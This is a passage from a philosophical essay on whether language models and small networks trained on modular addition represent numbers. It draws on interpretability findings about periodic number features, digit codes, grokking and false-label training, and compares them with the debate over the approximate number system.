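The theorem also depends on multiplication being part of the axioms. For addition alone, a computer can calculate every sum in some non-standard systems. One consists of pairs (*q*, *z*), where *q* is a non-negative fraction and *z* is a whole number that may be negative only if *q* is positive. To add two pairs, we add their first parts and their second parts separately. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on behave as the ordinary numbers. If we compare pairs by their first parts, and by their second parts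 only when the first are equal, then (1, 0) is larger than all of these. Every truth about addition that we can state without mentioning sets also holds in this system. So even for an ideal column adder, the computability of addition alone would not single out the natural numbers.

People face the same difficulty as networks. A person has also added only finitely many numbers, and her explanation of "finite" would be circular in the same way as the one given to Thoralf. If she still manages to talk about the natural numbers, the possibility of non-standard models is not by itself a reason to deny that a network represents them.

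## Whether the structure comes from arithmetic or from written text

Children learn about numbers partly by counting things, but a language model trained on text receives only numerals and words. A sceptic can accept that a finite system could represent numbers but deny that a language model does, arguing that the model's circles and waves reflect how people write numbers rather than the numbers themselves.

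The periods of the waves support the sceptic. Addition works the same way in any base, but the waves that stand out in language models have periods 2, 5 and 10, as one would expect from decimal notation. Fu and colleagues found peaks at these periods in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words near it. Counts of how often each number token occurs also have these peaks, perhaps because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than the numbers next to them. The similar codes that Štefánik and colleagues found in three model families could therefore come from similar training text.

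### Peaks without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues trained their transformer and LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored their probes for remainders, which were linear classifiers, by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. If there are *T* possible remainders, each equally common, then

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

For the last digit, *T* is 10, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The transformer's kappa of 85% means that the classifier got about 87% of last digits right. Kappa was close to zero for the plain counts and for the LSTM, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave.

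Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen however strong the wave is. A simplified version of their example places each number from 0 to 99 on a line:

position = 10 × (last digit) + *B* × (tens digit)

- If *B* is 0.1, 37 lies at 70.3. Every number ending in 7 lies between 70 and 70.9, well away from numbers with other endings, so a classifier can get every last digit right.
- If *B* is 50, 37 lies at 70 + 150 = 220, and 42 lies at 20 + 200 = 220. No classifier can tell from the position whether the last digit is 7 or 2.

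The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on the average position of the numbers with each ending. Numbers ending in 7 are on average 50 steps further along than numbers ending in 2, whatever *B* is. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each last digit. When *B* is 50, it classifies at most 19 of the 100 numbers correctly. If the line continues to 999, the limit falls to 10.9%, barely above chance.

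The theorem also states that a wave is necessary. If there is no wave of period 10, the ten groups have the same average position, and logistic regression, the fitting method Fu and colleagues used, learns nothing. The theorem extends this to every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 lie at position 0 on a line, 1, 3 and 5 lie at position 1, and 7 lies at position −3. The even and odd numbers have the same average position, 0, so there is no wave of period 2, but cutting the line at 0.5 correctly sorts seven of the eight numbers as even or odd.

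The peaks are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned any arithmetic. But number frequencies alone cannot explain readable remainders, because remainders can't be read from the counts even though the counts have the peaks. The network's design also matters, since the LSTM's kappa for the last digit rose from chance to 39% when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past that layer.

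Some large models also encode remainders that the last digit does not reveal. In DeepSeek-V3, kappa was 84% for remainders after division by 7 and 92% for division by 9. In Llama 3 8B, it was almost 100% for division by 3 but no better than chance for division by 7. These results count against the idea that models track only the endings of numerals, though the training text probably also contains multiplication tables and calendars.

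### What the training text contributes

To find out which features of text make remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited how much text it could use at once. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained under every change. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

| Change | What the change removes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4% |
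| At most eight numbers in view at once | Some of the relations among numbers | 77.2% |
| Only one number in view at once | All relations among numbers | 45.0% |
| Only 64 tokens in view at once | Distant context | 72.0% |
| Only two tokens in view at once | Nearly all context | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | The link between numbers and the words around them | 28.8% |
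| Every number replaced by a random draw | Everything except how often each number occurs | Chance |

The last row confirms that number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. The other rows show that both the surrounding words and the other numbers in a passage help make remainders readable. None of the changes removes only arithmetic. Hiding the other numbers, for example, hides worked sums but also prices, dates and page numbers. An experiment that deleted only calculations from the text would be more informative.

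The transformer trained on the original text also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random replacements. This suggests that what it had learned about numbers helped with arithmetic, but the random replacements had removed much more than readable remainders.

Text can produce a circle without a model being asked to calculate. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia. For two months, this frequency depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, and prove that if word vectors are built from counts with this symmetry, the months' coordinates rise and fall in waves over the year. With the pattern they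 found in Wikipedia, the two strongest waves place the months in a circle.

They then removed all information about which months occur near each other and rebuilt the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

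The sceptic can cite this circle as structure that comes from text. But the text has this pattern because there are seasons, so the circle also reflects something outside the text. Similarly, 49 and 51 may occur in similar passages because groups of 49 and 51 things are similar in size. Karkada and colleagues studied times and places, not arithmetic, so this extension to numbers is a conjecture.

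Where a structure came from also doesn't settle how a model uses it. Llama represents the months in a circle but does not appear to use that circle to add. Feucht and colleagues examined questions that Llama answered with the wrong month, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When they copied the relevant part of its state into an addition problem, Llama still gave the correct sum (20 + 10 = 30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month. It is hard to see how the frequencies of month names would produce that 30.

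### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition problems, which removed the influence of ordinary text. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 417,650 and 208,700, such a network has to add 650 and 700, output the token 350 and carry 1. It then adds 417, 208 and the carried 1 to get 626. Each output token *c* satisfies

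*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) modulo 1000

where *a* and *b* are the matching tokens of the two inputs. The networks developed clear peaks, and classifiers could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. These remainders are useful here because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000, so taking away 1000 leaves them unchanged.

In another version, every input and answer was a single token no greater than 999, so the problems were consistent with both addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111. The waves varied from run to run, and kappa stayed near chance for every remainder tested. In one run, the network still learned to answer problems it had not seen. A second comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Remainders became readable when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

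In these experiments, the decimal waves appeared when the network had to add numbers in pieces and carry between the pieces. The waves therefore do not require ordinary text, with its surplus of round numbers, but learning to add does not guarantee them either.

The choice of base also matters. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in three bases:

- In base 10, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became readable.
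- In base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable.
- In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the classifiers did no better than chance.

The first two results support the sceptic's claim that the periods come from the notation. Fu and colleagues explain the third with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into addition modulo 2 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 does not split in this way, because all the factors of 16 greater than 1 are even. This explanation is incomplete, because addition modulo 113 does not split either, yet networks trained on it learn clear waves. Distinguishing odd from even would also be useful in base 16, since 2 divides 16. So the notation influences which waves a network learns, but nobody has fully explained how.

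### Digit codes and spelling

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) also supports the sceptic. Levy and Geva looked for a separate circle for each decimal digit. Their probe for the tens digit, for example, should put 37, 137 and 532 at the same point, because all three have 3 as their tens digit. Together, the probes recovered every digit of numbers left out of training 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. The result for Llama is surprising because its tokenizer turns each number up to 999 into a single token, so the model's input does not separate the digits.

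A single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against a code for numerical value, because 2,000 numbers on one circle would be only 0.18 degrees apart. The helix code avoids this problem by combining several circles with a line.

The models' mistakes also look like mistakes about digits. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and Levy and Geva report that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. But a model that tracked remainders could make similar mistakes. The numbers 823 and 833 have the same position on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so such a model could easily confuse them without representing any written digits.

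To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's state to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. These changes produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Changing the number along a single line instead gave the intended result less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but Llama also relies on something else.

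Levy and Geva trained their probes only on numerals, but at the best layer the probes also recovered 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty". So the digit code in the states does not depend on the written characters alone. This evidence is limited because many English number words, such as "twenty-two", are also built on tens.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, to compare the influence of spelling and numerical value. For example, 331 is closer to 231 than to 357 in spelling, because only one digit differs, but it is closer to 357 in value. On average, spelling alone explained about 21% of the variation in the ratings, value alone explained about 61%, and the two together explained about 73%. When the prompt specified that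 the inputs were integers, the share for spelling fell to about 16%. Ratings are outputs, so they are indirect evidence about internal states, but they suggest that these models respond both to numerals as strings and to their values.

### Why place-value notation also mirrors arithmetic

So far, the sceptic has treated mirroring decimal notation as an alternative to mirroring numbers. But decimal notation has a structural correspondence with arithmetic of its own. Every whole number has exactly one decimal numeral, if we ignore extra zeros at the front. The column method turns the numerals for two numbers into the numeral for their sum. If we write ⊞ for the column method, then

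numeral(*a*) ⊞ numeral(*b*) = numeral(*a* + *b*)

for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. This is an isomorphism, so a code that mirrors numerals and the column method also mirrors numbers and addition. Carrying is a rule for handling written digits, but it works because ten ones make one ten.

The same reply applies to the periods. The last digit of a numeral is the number's remainder after division by ten, and 37 things grouped in tens leave 7 over whether or not anyone writes the number down. The notation explains why a model tracks this remainder rather than, say, the remainder after division by twelve. A map with a scale in miles also depends on a convention, but it still shows distances.

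This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that decimal periods rule out content about numbers. It doesn't establish that the states are about numbers, because the numerals fit the same structure equally well. It also doesn't cover some things a model might learn about numerals, such as how many digits two of them share or how often people write them, because the column method does not preserve these. People may write 50 far more often than 49, for example, but this doesn't affect the result of adding either one to another number.

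The sceptic's better position is that the states mirror how numerals look and where people use them. An experiment could distinguish this position from the view that the states mirror arithmetic, which it could not do if the sceptic appealed only to decimal notation.

### Strengthening each correspondence separately

Williams describes an experiment for this kind of dispute, using countries and capitals. A model's states might correspond to which city is the capital of which country, or only to which names occur together in text. These can differ, since people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams proposes adjusting the arrangement of the states to match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting it to match the text more closely, and comparing how much each change improves the model's success. If the model uses the match with the real capitals, then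 at some layer strengthening that match should help more than strengthening the match with the text, and weakening it should do more harm.

Round numbers could play the part of Sydney in a version for arithmetic. The peaks in the token counts fit the idea that round numbers are unusually common, but they do not show which numbers are common, so an experimenter would have to check this first. The experiment could then go as follows:

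1. Remove calculations from a large sample of text and measure how similar the contexts of each pair of numbers are. If people use round numbers in distinctive ways, such as for estimates, this text arrangement will put 50 nearer to 100 than to 49. An arithmetical arrangement, such as the helix, puts 50 next to 49 and 51.
2. Fit both arrangements to the model's number states, with the same number of adjustable terms.
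3. Move the states for the input numbers a small distance towards the arithmetical arrangement. In separate runs, move them the same distance towards the text arrangement and in a random direction.
4. Compare the effects on problems with round numbers, such as 50 + 40, and on problems without them, such as 49 + 38.

If the model's success depends on arithmetical structure, the move towards the arithmetical arrangement should help more, including on 49 + 38, while the move towards the text arrangement would separate 49 from 50 and should cause errors. If success depends on how people use numerals, the text arrangement should help more. A third arrangement, based on spelling, could be tested with numbers like those of Marjieh and colleagues, for which similarity in spelling doesn't match closeness in value.

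For a model that has only been pre-trained, success would again mean predicting likely continuations, which need not be exact sums. After "49 guests and 38 staff, or about", 90 may be more likely than 87. But the model could reach 90 by calculating 87 and rounding it, so strengthening the arithmetical arrangement might make even 90 more probable.

Llama 3.1 8B already gets 98% of two-digit sums right, which leaves little room for improvement. Sums of seven two-digit numbers would be more suitable, since Levy and Geva report that Llama 3 8B gets only about half of them right. Weakening each arrangement may also have a clearer effect than strengthening it, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment on the locations of cities.

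Small changes may not affect the answer. Feucht and colleagues replaced the waves for one sum in Llama's state with the waves for another, to make "four months after March" lead to June instead of July. They had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the originals. Changes that large could damage the state in other ways, so the experiment needs the random direction for comparison.

A result in favour of the arithmetical arrangement would be good evidence that the model does not rely only on how numerals look and where people use them. But we still could not tell whether the states represent numbers or represent numerals that combine by the column method, because the two have exactly the same structure.

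## Training cases in which structure and success come apart

A language model that adds well has both structured number states and accepted answers, so it is hard to tell which of the two determines what the states represent. Small networks trained on modular addition make the two easier to separate. Early in training, such a network can match every training label while the circular arrangement of its number states contributes almost nothing to its answers. When experimenters include false answers among the labels, part of a network can have the structure of addition even though it pushes the output toward answers the checker rejects.

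### The phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network, which had labels for 30% of the pairs, for 40,000 epochs, or passes through those pairs. Once they knew which five waves the finished network relied on, they looked for the same waves at earlier points in training. They used two measures of error:

- *Restricted loss* is the error that remains when they keep only the five waves in *a* + *b* and remove nearly everything else from the scores. It falls as the circular mechanism becomes able to solve the problems by itself.
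- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when they remove only those five waves. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circular mechanism for answers it already gets right.

| Phase | Epochs | Error on training pairs | Error on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
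| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

By about epoch 1,400 the network has memorised its training labels. For the next 8,000 epochs its performance barely changes on training pairs or unseen pairs, but removing the five waves harms that performance more and more. Accuracy on unseen pairs rises only afterwards, while the network loses the answers it memorised. In four other runs, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases, partly overlapping, in a network trained on another operation with a similar algebraic structure.

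The network changes its method after it already answers the training pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circular mechanism never formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and differ in efficiency under weight decay. This explanation also correctly predicted that a grokked network can later lose its general method.

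So after memorisation, further success in matching the labels explains little of the circles' growth. This need not matter to a function theorist, because the circles still have the function of matching the labels, just as a lighter bone still has the function of bearing a load.

### Waves in networks that have only memorised

Restricted and excluded loss track only the waves that the finished network uses, so they might miss other useful structure in a memorising network. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for such structure in networks with one layer of 256 neurons that add modulo 97. When these networks first matched 99% of their training labels, they got practically none of the unseen sums right. Swaroop then built a new network from clean waves, using the frequency and phase of the strongest wave in each original neuron's weights. The new network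 got 85% of the unseen sums right. The same procedure applied to random weights did no better than chance, so the procedure alone does not explain the 85%.

The memorising networks' weights largely contained the frequencies and phases needed for addition, but the networks could not yet use them to answer new sums correctly. Swaroop's reconstruction makes all the waves equally strong and discards everything else in the weights. When Swaroop kept the strengths and offsets the networks had learned, accuracy was only 37% to 63%, across networks trained with different shares of false labels. Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there is therefore a little too strong.

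He and colleagues describe a similar case, in which several waves grow within each neuron during the memorising stage and weight decay later removes all but one. Their memorising network also answered 8 + 5 correctly whenever its training pairs included 5 + 8. This success requires no number structure, because the network first adds its two embeddings, so both orders produce the same vector.

### When number content would appear

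On the strong structural view, a state represents a number as soon as it has the right place among the other states, whether or not anything uses that place. Swaroop's results suggest that this could happen before a network gets any unseen sums right. If every relation counts, Newman's objection implies that the states represent numbers even before training starts.

Suppose instead that what a state represents depends on the network's success at matching the training labels. By about epoch 1,400, the network matches all of them. But it succeeds on each pair separately, and none of this success depends on how 100 is related to 101. On this view, the network's states represent, at most, which token the checker accepts for each pair.

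Shea's theory puts the change in between, when success on the training pairs comes to depend on relations among the states. Excluded loss, a rough measure of this dependence, rises during circuit formation. Number content would therefore appear somewhere between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network's performance stays almost the same. The difference does show up under intervention, since removing the five waves harms the network much more at epoch 9,000 than at epoch 1,400. But the result will seem odd to anyone who thinks a difference in content must show up in ordinary behaviour.

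A success theorist could reply that unseen problems should count too. The network's states would then gain number content during cleanup, when the network begins to answer those problems correctly. This fits the common-sense idea that someone has learned to add only when she can do new sums. But the experimenters measured the answers to unseen pairs without using them in training, so those answers had no effect on the weights and cannot be part of a history of selection. The success theorist would have to count answers that the checker *would* accept if anyone submitted them.

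Even this version has an awkward consequence. *A Toy Model of Universality* explains that good performance on unseen pairs requires both a general method and the absence of memorised answers that interfere with it. Nanda and colleagues say that the circuit forms well before grokking. Late in circuit formation, then, a network could have a working method for adding and still fail on new pairs because memorised answers interfere. If number content requires success on unseen pairs, deleting those answers would give the number states a content they had lacked, although it would leave the states and their relations unchanged.

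Another reply is that the content stays the same while its vehicle changes. A child may first learn "7 × 8 = 56" by heart and later learn to work it out, but the sentence means the same to her throughout. Similarly, the network's answer to a labelled pair could have the same content at epochs 1,400 and 14,000, even if a stored answer carries that content at first and a circular mechanism carries it later.

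The comparison with the child is of limited help, because the child's numerals already have a meaning from outside these sums, while the network's tokens have only its training. A content that stays fixed must also explain the network's success both before and after grokking. "The accepted token is 37" does this better than a content about remainders, since memorised answers do not depend on any relation among remainders. A success theorist who holds content fixed therefore has reason to return to contents about tokens.

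### Whether content can come by degrees

No single epoch in circuit formation looks like the point when the network's states begin to represent numbers. Nanda and colleagues describe a smooth transition on the training pairs from the memorised solution to the circular one. Partway through, both solutions contribute to the same score.

If content determines when a state is accurate, it is hard to make sense of a state that represents 37 to degree 0.4, because the answer 38 is either a mistake or not. But the facts that fix content can come in degrees. A network's success can depend slightly, mostly or entirely on the match between its states and addition. Baldness similarly depends on how much hair a man has, though there is no exact number of hairs at which it begins. On this view, the states clearly lack number content early in training and clearly have it by the end, and in the middle it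 is indeterminate whether they have it.

This seems the best description of grokking for someone who accepts Shea's conditions. A researcher can measure how much the network depends on the waves at each point in training, so the attribution need not be arbitrary. The dependence can also shrink, so if a grokked network goes back to memorising, its number content should gradually fade. A strict function theorist might object that a thing either was or was not selected for an effect. But training selects through thousands of small changes to the weights, and the circular mechanism's part in matching labels grows over many of them.

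### Training on false labels

In grokking, a network has success before it makes much use of structure. False labels can produce structure without success, because a network that follows the rule is marked wrong wherever the label is false. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. In their main example, they used half of the 9,409 pairs for training and replaced 35% of those pairs' labels, about 1,650, with random ones.

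Without any measures against memorising, the network learned both. It matched nearly all its training labels, including the false ones, and also gave the true remainder for nearly all the unseen pairs. To find out how it did this, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron for how far a single wave dominates its weights. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the strengths of the wave components in a set of weights, the score is

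(*s*₁⁴ + *s*₂⁴ + …) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)²

The score is 1 if one component has all the strength and 1/97 if 97 components are equally strong. Each neuron's score is the average over its input and output weights. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

They then removed neurons one at a time. When they began with the lowest scores, the network gradually stopped reproducing the false labels but stayed accurate on unseen pairs and on pairs with true labels. When they began with the highest scores, it lost accuracy on unseen pairs but kept reproducing the false labels. They conclude that the network contains separate groups of neurons for the rule and for the exceptions.

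With strong enough weight decay, the network still answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the training labels fell to about 65%, because it now gave the true remainder where the label was false. This made it much worse by the checker's standard. During training, it first reached high accuracy on both sets of pairs, and then its training accuracy dropped suddenly as it unlearned the false answers. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, also eliminated most of the memorising neurons. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left them in place but reduced their influence on the answer.

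*Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows how little the labels alone determine. Its networks had 10% false labels and differed only in the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Matches all true and false labels, gets no unseen sums right |
| 0.0001 | Matches almost all labels and gets almost all unseen sums right |
| 0.0005 | Gets unseen sums right and ignores the false labels |
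| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

The networks in the first two rows have nearly the same record with the checker, yet only one of them can add.

Later work qualifies the claim that rule and exceptions belong to separate neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) gave networks false labels for up to 80% of their training pairs. With that many false labels, the networks answered unseen pairs poorly, but their accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant wave in each neuron's weights. Removing whole neurons helped much less. The rule was therefore spread across the network, often in the same neurons as the memorised answers.

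Swaroop found a similar gap in networks trained with 30% false labels. The trained networks got 0.4% of unseen sums right, while networks rebuilt from their waves got 95.8%. In both studies the experimenter, not the network, separated the waves from the rest. These networks have the structure of addition in their weights, but that structure explains little of what they do on new problems. On Shea's theory, they are therefore much weaker candidates for number content than the networks Doshi and colleagues studied.

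### A label of 51 for 20 + 30

Suppose a network's training pairs include 20 + 30 with the false label 51. The true sum is 50 in ordinary addition and also modulo 97 or 113. If the network uses the same five frequencies as the main network of Nanda and colleagues, and weights them equally, its circular mechanism gives 50 a score of 5 and 51 a score of about −2. To produce 51, the rest of the network has to raise 51's score by more than 7 for this pair.

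Three versions of the network can help test an account of content. The first has memorised the exception and answers 51, which the checker accepts. The second has lost its stored exceptions through weight decay and answers 50, which the checker rejects. The third answers 52 because the step that combines its inputs is damaged. A plausible account should count 52 as an error. It should also explain what has gone wrong in the network when the answer that fits arithmetic, 50, differs from the answer the checker accepts, 51.

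There are at least four ways to combine structure and success into a rule for such cases. The table shows what follows from each.

| Rule | 51, matching the label | 50, against the label | 52, after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure decides | Wrong only if something makes addition the standard | Right, on the same condition | Wrong, on the same condition |
| Success decides | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
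| Success selects the target and structure supplies the content | Wrong if the target is the sum, right if it is the label | Right if the target is the sum, wrong if it is the label | Wrong |
| No determinate content unless both agree | Neither | Neither | Neither |

If structure determines what the output states represent, they represent 50, 51 and 52 because of their places on the circle. But as with the worn five-state device, the network's actual processing includes the exception, so treating the exception as interference requires a further fact about what the network is supposed to do.

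Letting success decide supplies a standard, but the standard no longer fits any assignment of numbers to the input states. Let *x* be the content of the state for 20 and *y* the content of the state for 30, and suppose that the output states already have their usual meanings. If the labels for 20 + 20 and 30 + 30 are true, then

2*x* = 40, 2*y* = 60 and *x* + *y* = 51

The first two equations give *x* = 20 and *y* = 30, even modulo 97 or 113, so *x* + *y* = 50. No contents for the two states make all three accepted answers correct. This is no problem if the states represent only tokens, because it is true that the checker accepts 51 for this pair. A success theorist who wants number content can best respond by choosing the contents that explain the most success and treating the false label as the checker's mistake. In the main example of Doshi and colleagues, addition fits about 65% of the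 labels. In Liu and Lu's most extreme case it fits only 20%, but each particular error, such as being too high by 1, accounts for only about 0.7%. Addition is still by far the best simple rule, although a full list of the labels would fit them all.

Under a rule that content is indeterminate unless structure and success agree, the network cannot be in error where the two conflict. If the rule applies to single pairs, none of the three answers to 20 + 30 is right or wrong, including the one that damage produced. If it applies to number states, it is much too strict. In the example of Doshi and colleagues, each number is the first input in about 48 training pairs, and about 17 of these have random labels, so every number state would lack determinate content even though the network adds unseen pairs almost perfectly. Agreement between structure and success is good evidence of number content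 but should not be required for it.

The remaining rule, which relies on Cummins's distinction between target and content, correctly counts the damaged network's output as an error. If the damage affects only the step that combines the inputs, the output states keep their places on the circle. The output therefore still has the content 52, which is wrong whether the target is 50 or 51.

For the undamaged networks, the target depends on how we describe their success. It is 51 if the network succeeded by matching the stored label for each pair, but 50 if the circular mechanism succeeded because it gave sums. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* provides some evidence for the second description. The neurons with the cleanest waves grew mainly because of the correctly labelled pairs, and the false labels contributed almost nothing. If a mechanism's function depends on the successes that made it grow,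 the function of these neurons is to give the sum. The stored exception has a different history, and its function is to produce the accepted token for one pair. When the network answers 51, the exception performs this function and prevents the circular mechanism from giving the sum.

This explains why the conflict arises and where in the network it does, without making the false label true. It works less well where the same neurons carry both the waves and the memorised answers. Liu and Lu point out that the two parts do not add up to the whole network, because each neuron transforms its total input. Functions would then have to belong to components of the weights rather than to whole neurons.

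The roles of success and structure are also less separate than Cummins's terms suggest. Addition modulo 113 allows 112 labellings, so a state's place on the circle gives it the content 50 only if the output tokens already stand for numbers. The rule also can't use every structure in the weights, because it would then give number content to waves that only an experimenter can extract. It works best with Shea's restriction to correspondences that the network uses, which makes success contribute to content as well as to the target.

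## The debate over whether approximate magnitude systems represent number

Humans and many other animals can judge, without counting, roughly how many things they see or hear. Psychologists attribute this ability to an *approximate number system*. Because its judgements are inexact, some researchers conclude that it does not represent number at all. Their arguments, if sound, may also apply to neural networks whose number states are blurred or unevenly spaced.

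The system follows Weber's law, so how easily it tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Telling 10 from 20 is as easy as telling 20 from 40. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck (2021) defend the view that the system represents numbers and describe the main experiments. Xu and Spelke showed six-month-old infants displays of 8 dots until the infants lost interest. They looked longer again when the number changed to 16 or 4, but not when it changed to 12. In another study, newborns heard a series of tones and then looked longer at displays with the same number of items. Adults judge a display to contain fewer items when thin lines join some of the dots into dumbbells, but a small gap in each line greatly reduces this effect.

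### Congruency, confounds and imprecision

Critics argue that a system for representing number would ignore irrelevant sizes, but the approximate magnitude system does not. People asked which of two numerals is larger answer faster when the larger number also appears in a larger font, and the area over which dots are spread affects estimates of how many there are. Clarke and Beck reply that this argument from congruency would also imply that people fail to perceive duration, since size affects judgements of duration too, and nobody accepts that conclusion. The interference may occur before or after the system operates.

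The same reply applies to language models. Marjieh and colleagues found that spelling affects models' judgments of how similar two numbers are, and they point out that a model must treat digits such as 911 sometimes as a number and sometimes as a string. A model could have a code for numerical value even if these two treatments interfere with each other.

The argument from confounds is harder to answer, because number never varies alone. Nine dots also have a total area, a density and an average size, and an experimenter who holds one of these constant has to let another vary. People might therefore switch between these cues without representing number. Clarke and Beck accept that this is conceivable, but object that no critic has given a rule for switching that explains the results as a whole. Tones have no area, so area cannot explain how newborns match tones with dots. When a line joins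 two dots into a dumbbell, a small gap in the line hardly changes the area, but it changes the number of items people judge there to be. Clarke and Beck compare this to depth perception, where the visual system uses several cues but represents depth, because depth explains what the cues are for.

According to the argument from imprecision, the system cannot represent number because numbers are exact and the system cannot reliably tell 23 things from 22. Clarke and Beck think this argument assumes that representing something requires sensitivity to all its essential properties. That assumption is false, since people can want a glass of water without knowing that water is H₂O. It is more plausible that representing something requires sensitivity to some essential property, and they argue that the system meets this weaker requirement. How many things there are depends on what one counts. Ten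 shoes are five pairs, although they weigh the same either way. Clarke and Beck call this the *second-order character* of number. They cite the dumbbell effect as evidence that the system is sensitive to it, because joining two dots changes what counts as one item.

If they are right, imprecision alone does not prevent the line in GPT-J's number states from representing numbers, even though sums computed on that line usually land nearest to a wrong answer. But their positive argument does not apply to GPT-J, because a model that receives the token "37" does not have to select what to count. GPT-J's sensitivity to addition might satisfy the weaker principle instead, but that would not distinguish numbers from numerals combined by the column method, which have the same structure.

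### Alternatives to number

Many psychologists say that the approximate magnitude system represents "numerosities". Clarke and Beck object that almost nobody has explained how these would differ from numbers. They point out that perception of distance is also inexact, but nobody says that people perceive "distancosity". On their view, the approximate system and exact number concepts refer to the same numbers in different ways, as analogue and digital clocks both show the time. Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, agree that the system represents number but defend the disputed word. They use "numerosity" for the number of items in a stimulus, to distinguish it from numerals and mathematical objects. The distinction is useful for networks too, because a sequence of 37 tokens differs from the single token "37".

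Tyler Burge's more substantial alternative is that the system represents "pure magnitudes", an ancient Greek notion that covers both whole numbers and continuous quantities such as length. Clarke and Beck reply that this notion ignores the second-order character of number. Burge and two co-authors answer that pure magnitudes can also measure how many members a group has. In *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, a response to 26 commentaries, Clarke and Beck say that a pure magnitude of that sort is a natural number.

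Clarke and Beck admit they have no theory of content that explains why the system represents numbers rather than numerosities, and they think Shea's theory does not work at the right level of detail. They rely partly on a preference for things that science already recognises. This preference helps little with networks, because science already recognises numbers, remainders and numerals.

Rafael Núñez and his co-authors argue that numerical thought depends on public symbols, so they call the approximate system "quantical" rather than numerical. Clarke and Beck agree that people can do new things once they learn number words, but reply that "quantical" does not distinguish the system from one that responds to duration or distance. If Núñez is right, language models have something that numerical thought requires and infants lack, because the models learn from public numerals. But learning from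 numerals does not settle the disputed question of whether they stand for numbers inside the model.

Marshall (2021), in *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes*, argues that saying the system senses groups of objects explains as much as saying it senses numbers. Marshall also doubts the evidence that the system is sensitive to the second-order character of number. Clarke and Beck respond by citing further experiments on joined dots. They also say that perception can pick up objective facts about number, such as there being five apples on a counter. This explains how perceiving number is possible, but someone who prefers the explanation in terms of groups could accept it too.

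Their reply to Bermúdez is stronger. He suggests that the system represents only comparisons, such as one group being larger than another, which we can establish by pairing off the members. But preschool children can compare visible dots with dots they saw before a screen covered them. The displays contained up to 58 dots, far too many to remember individually, so the children must have stored something about how many there were.

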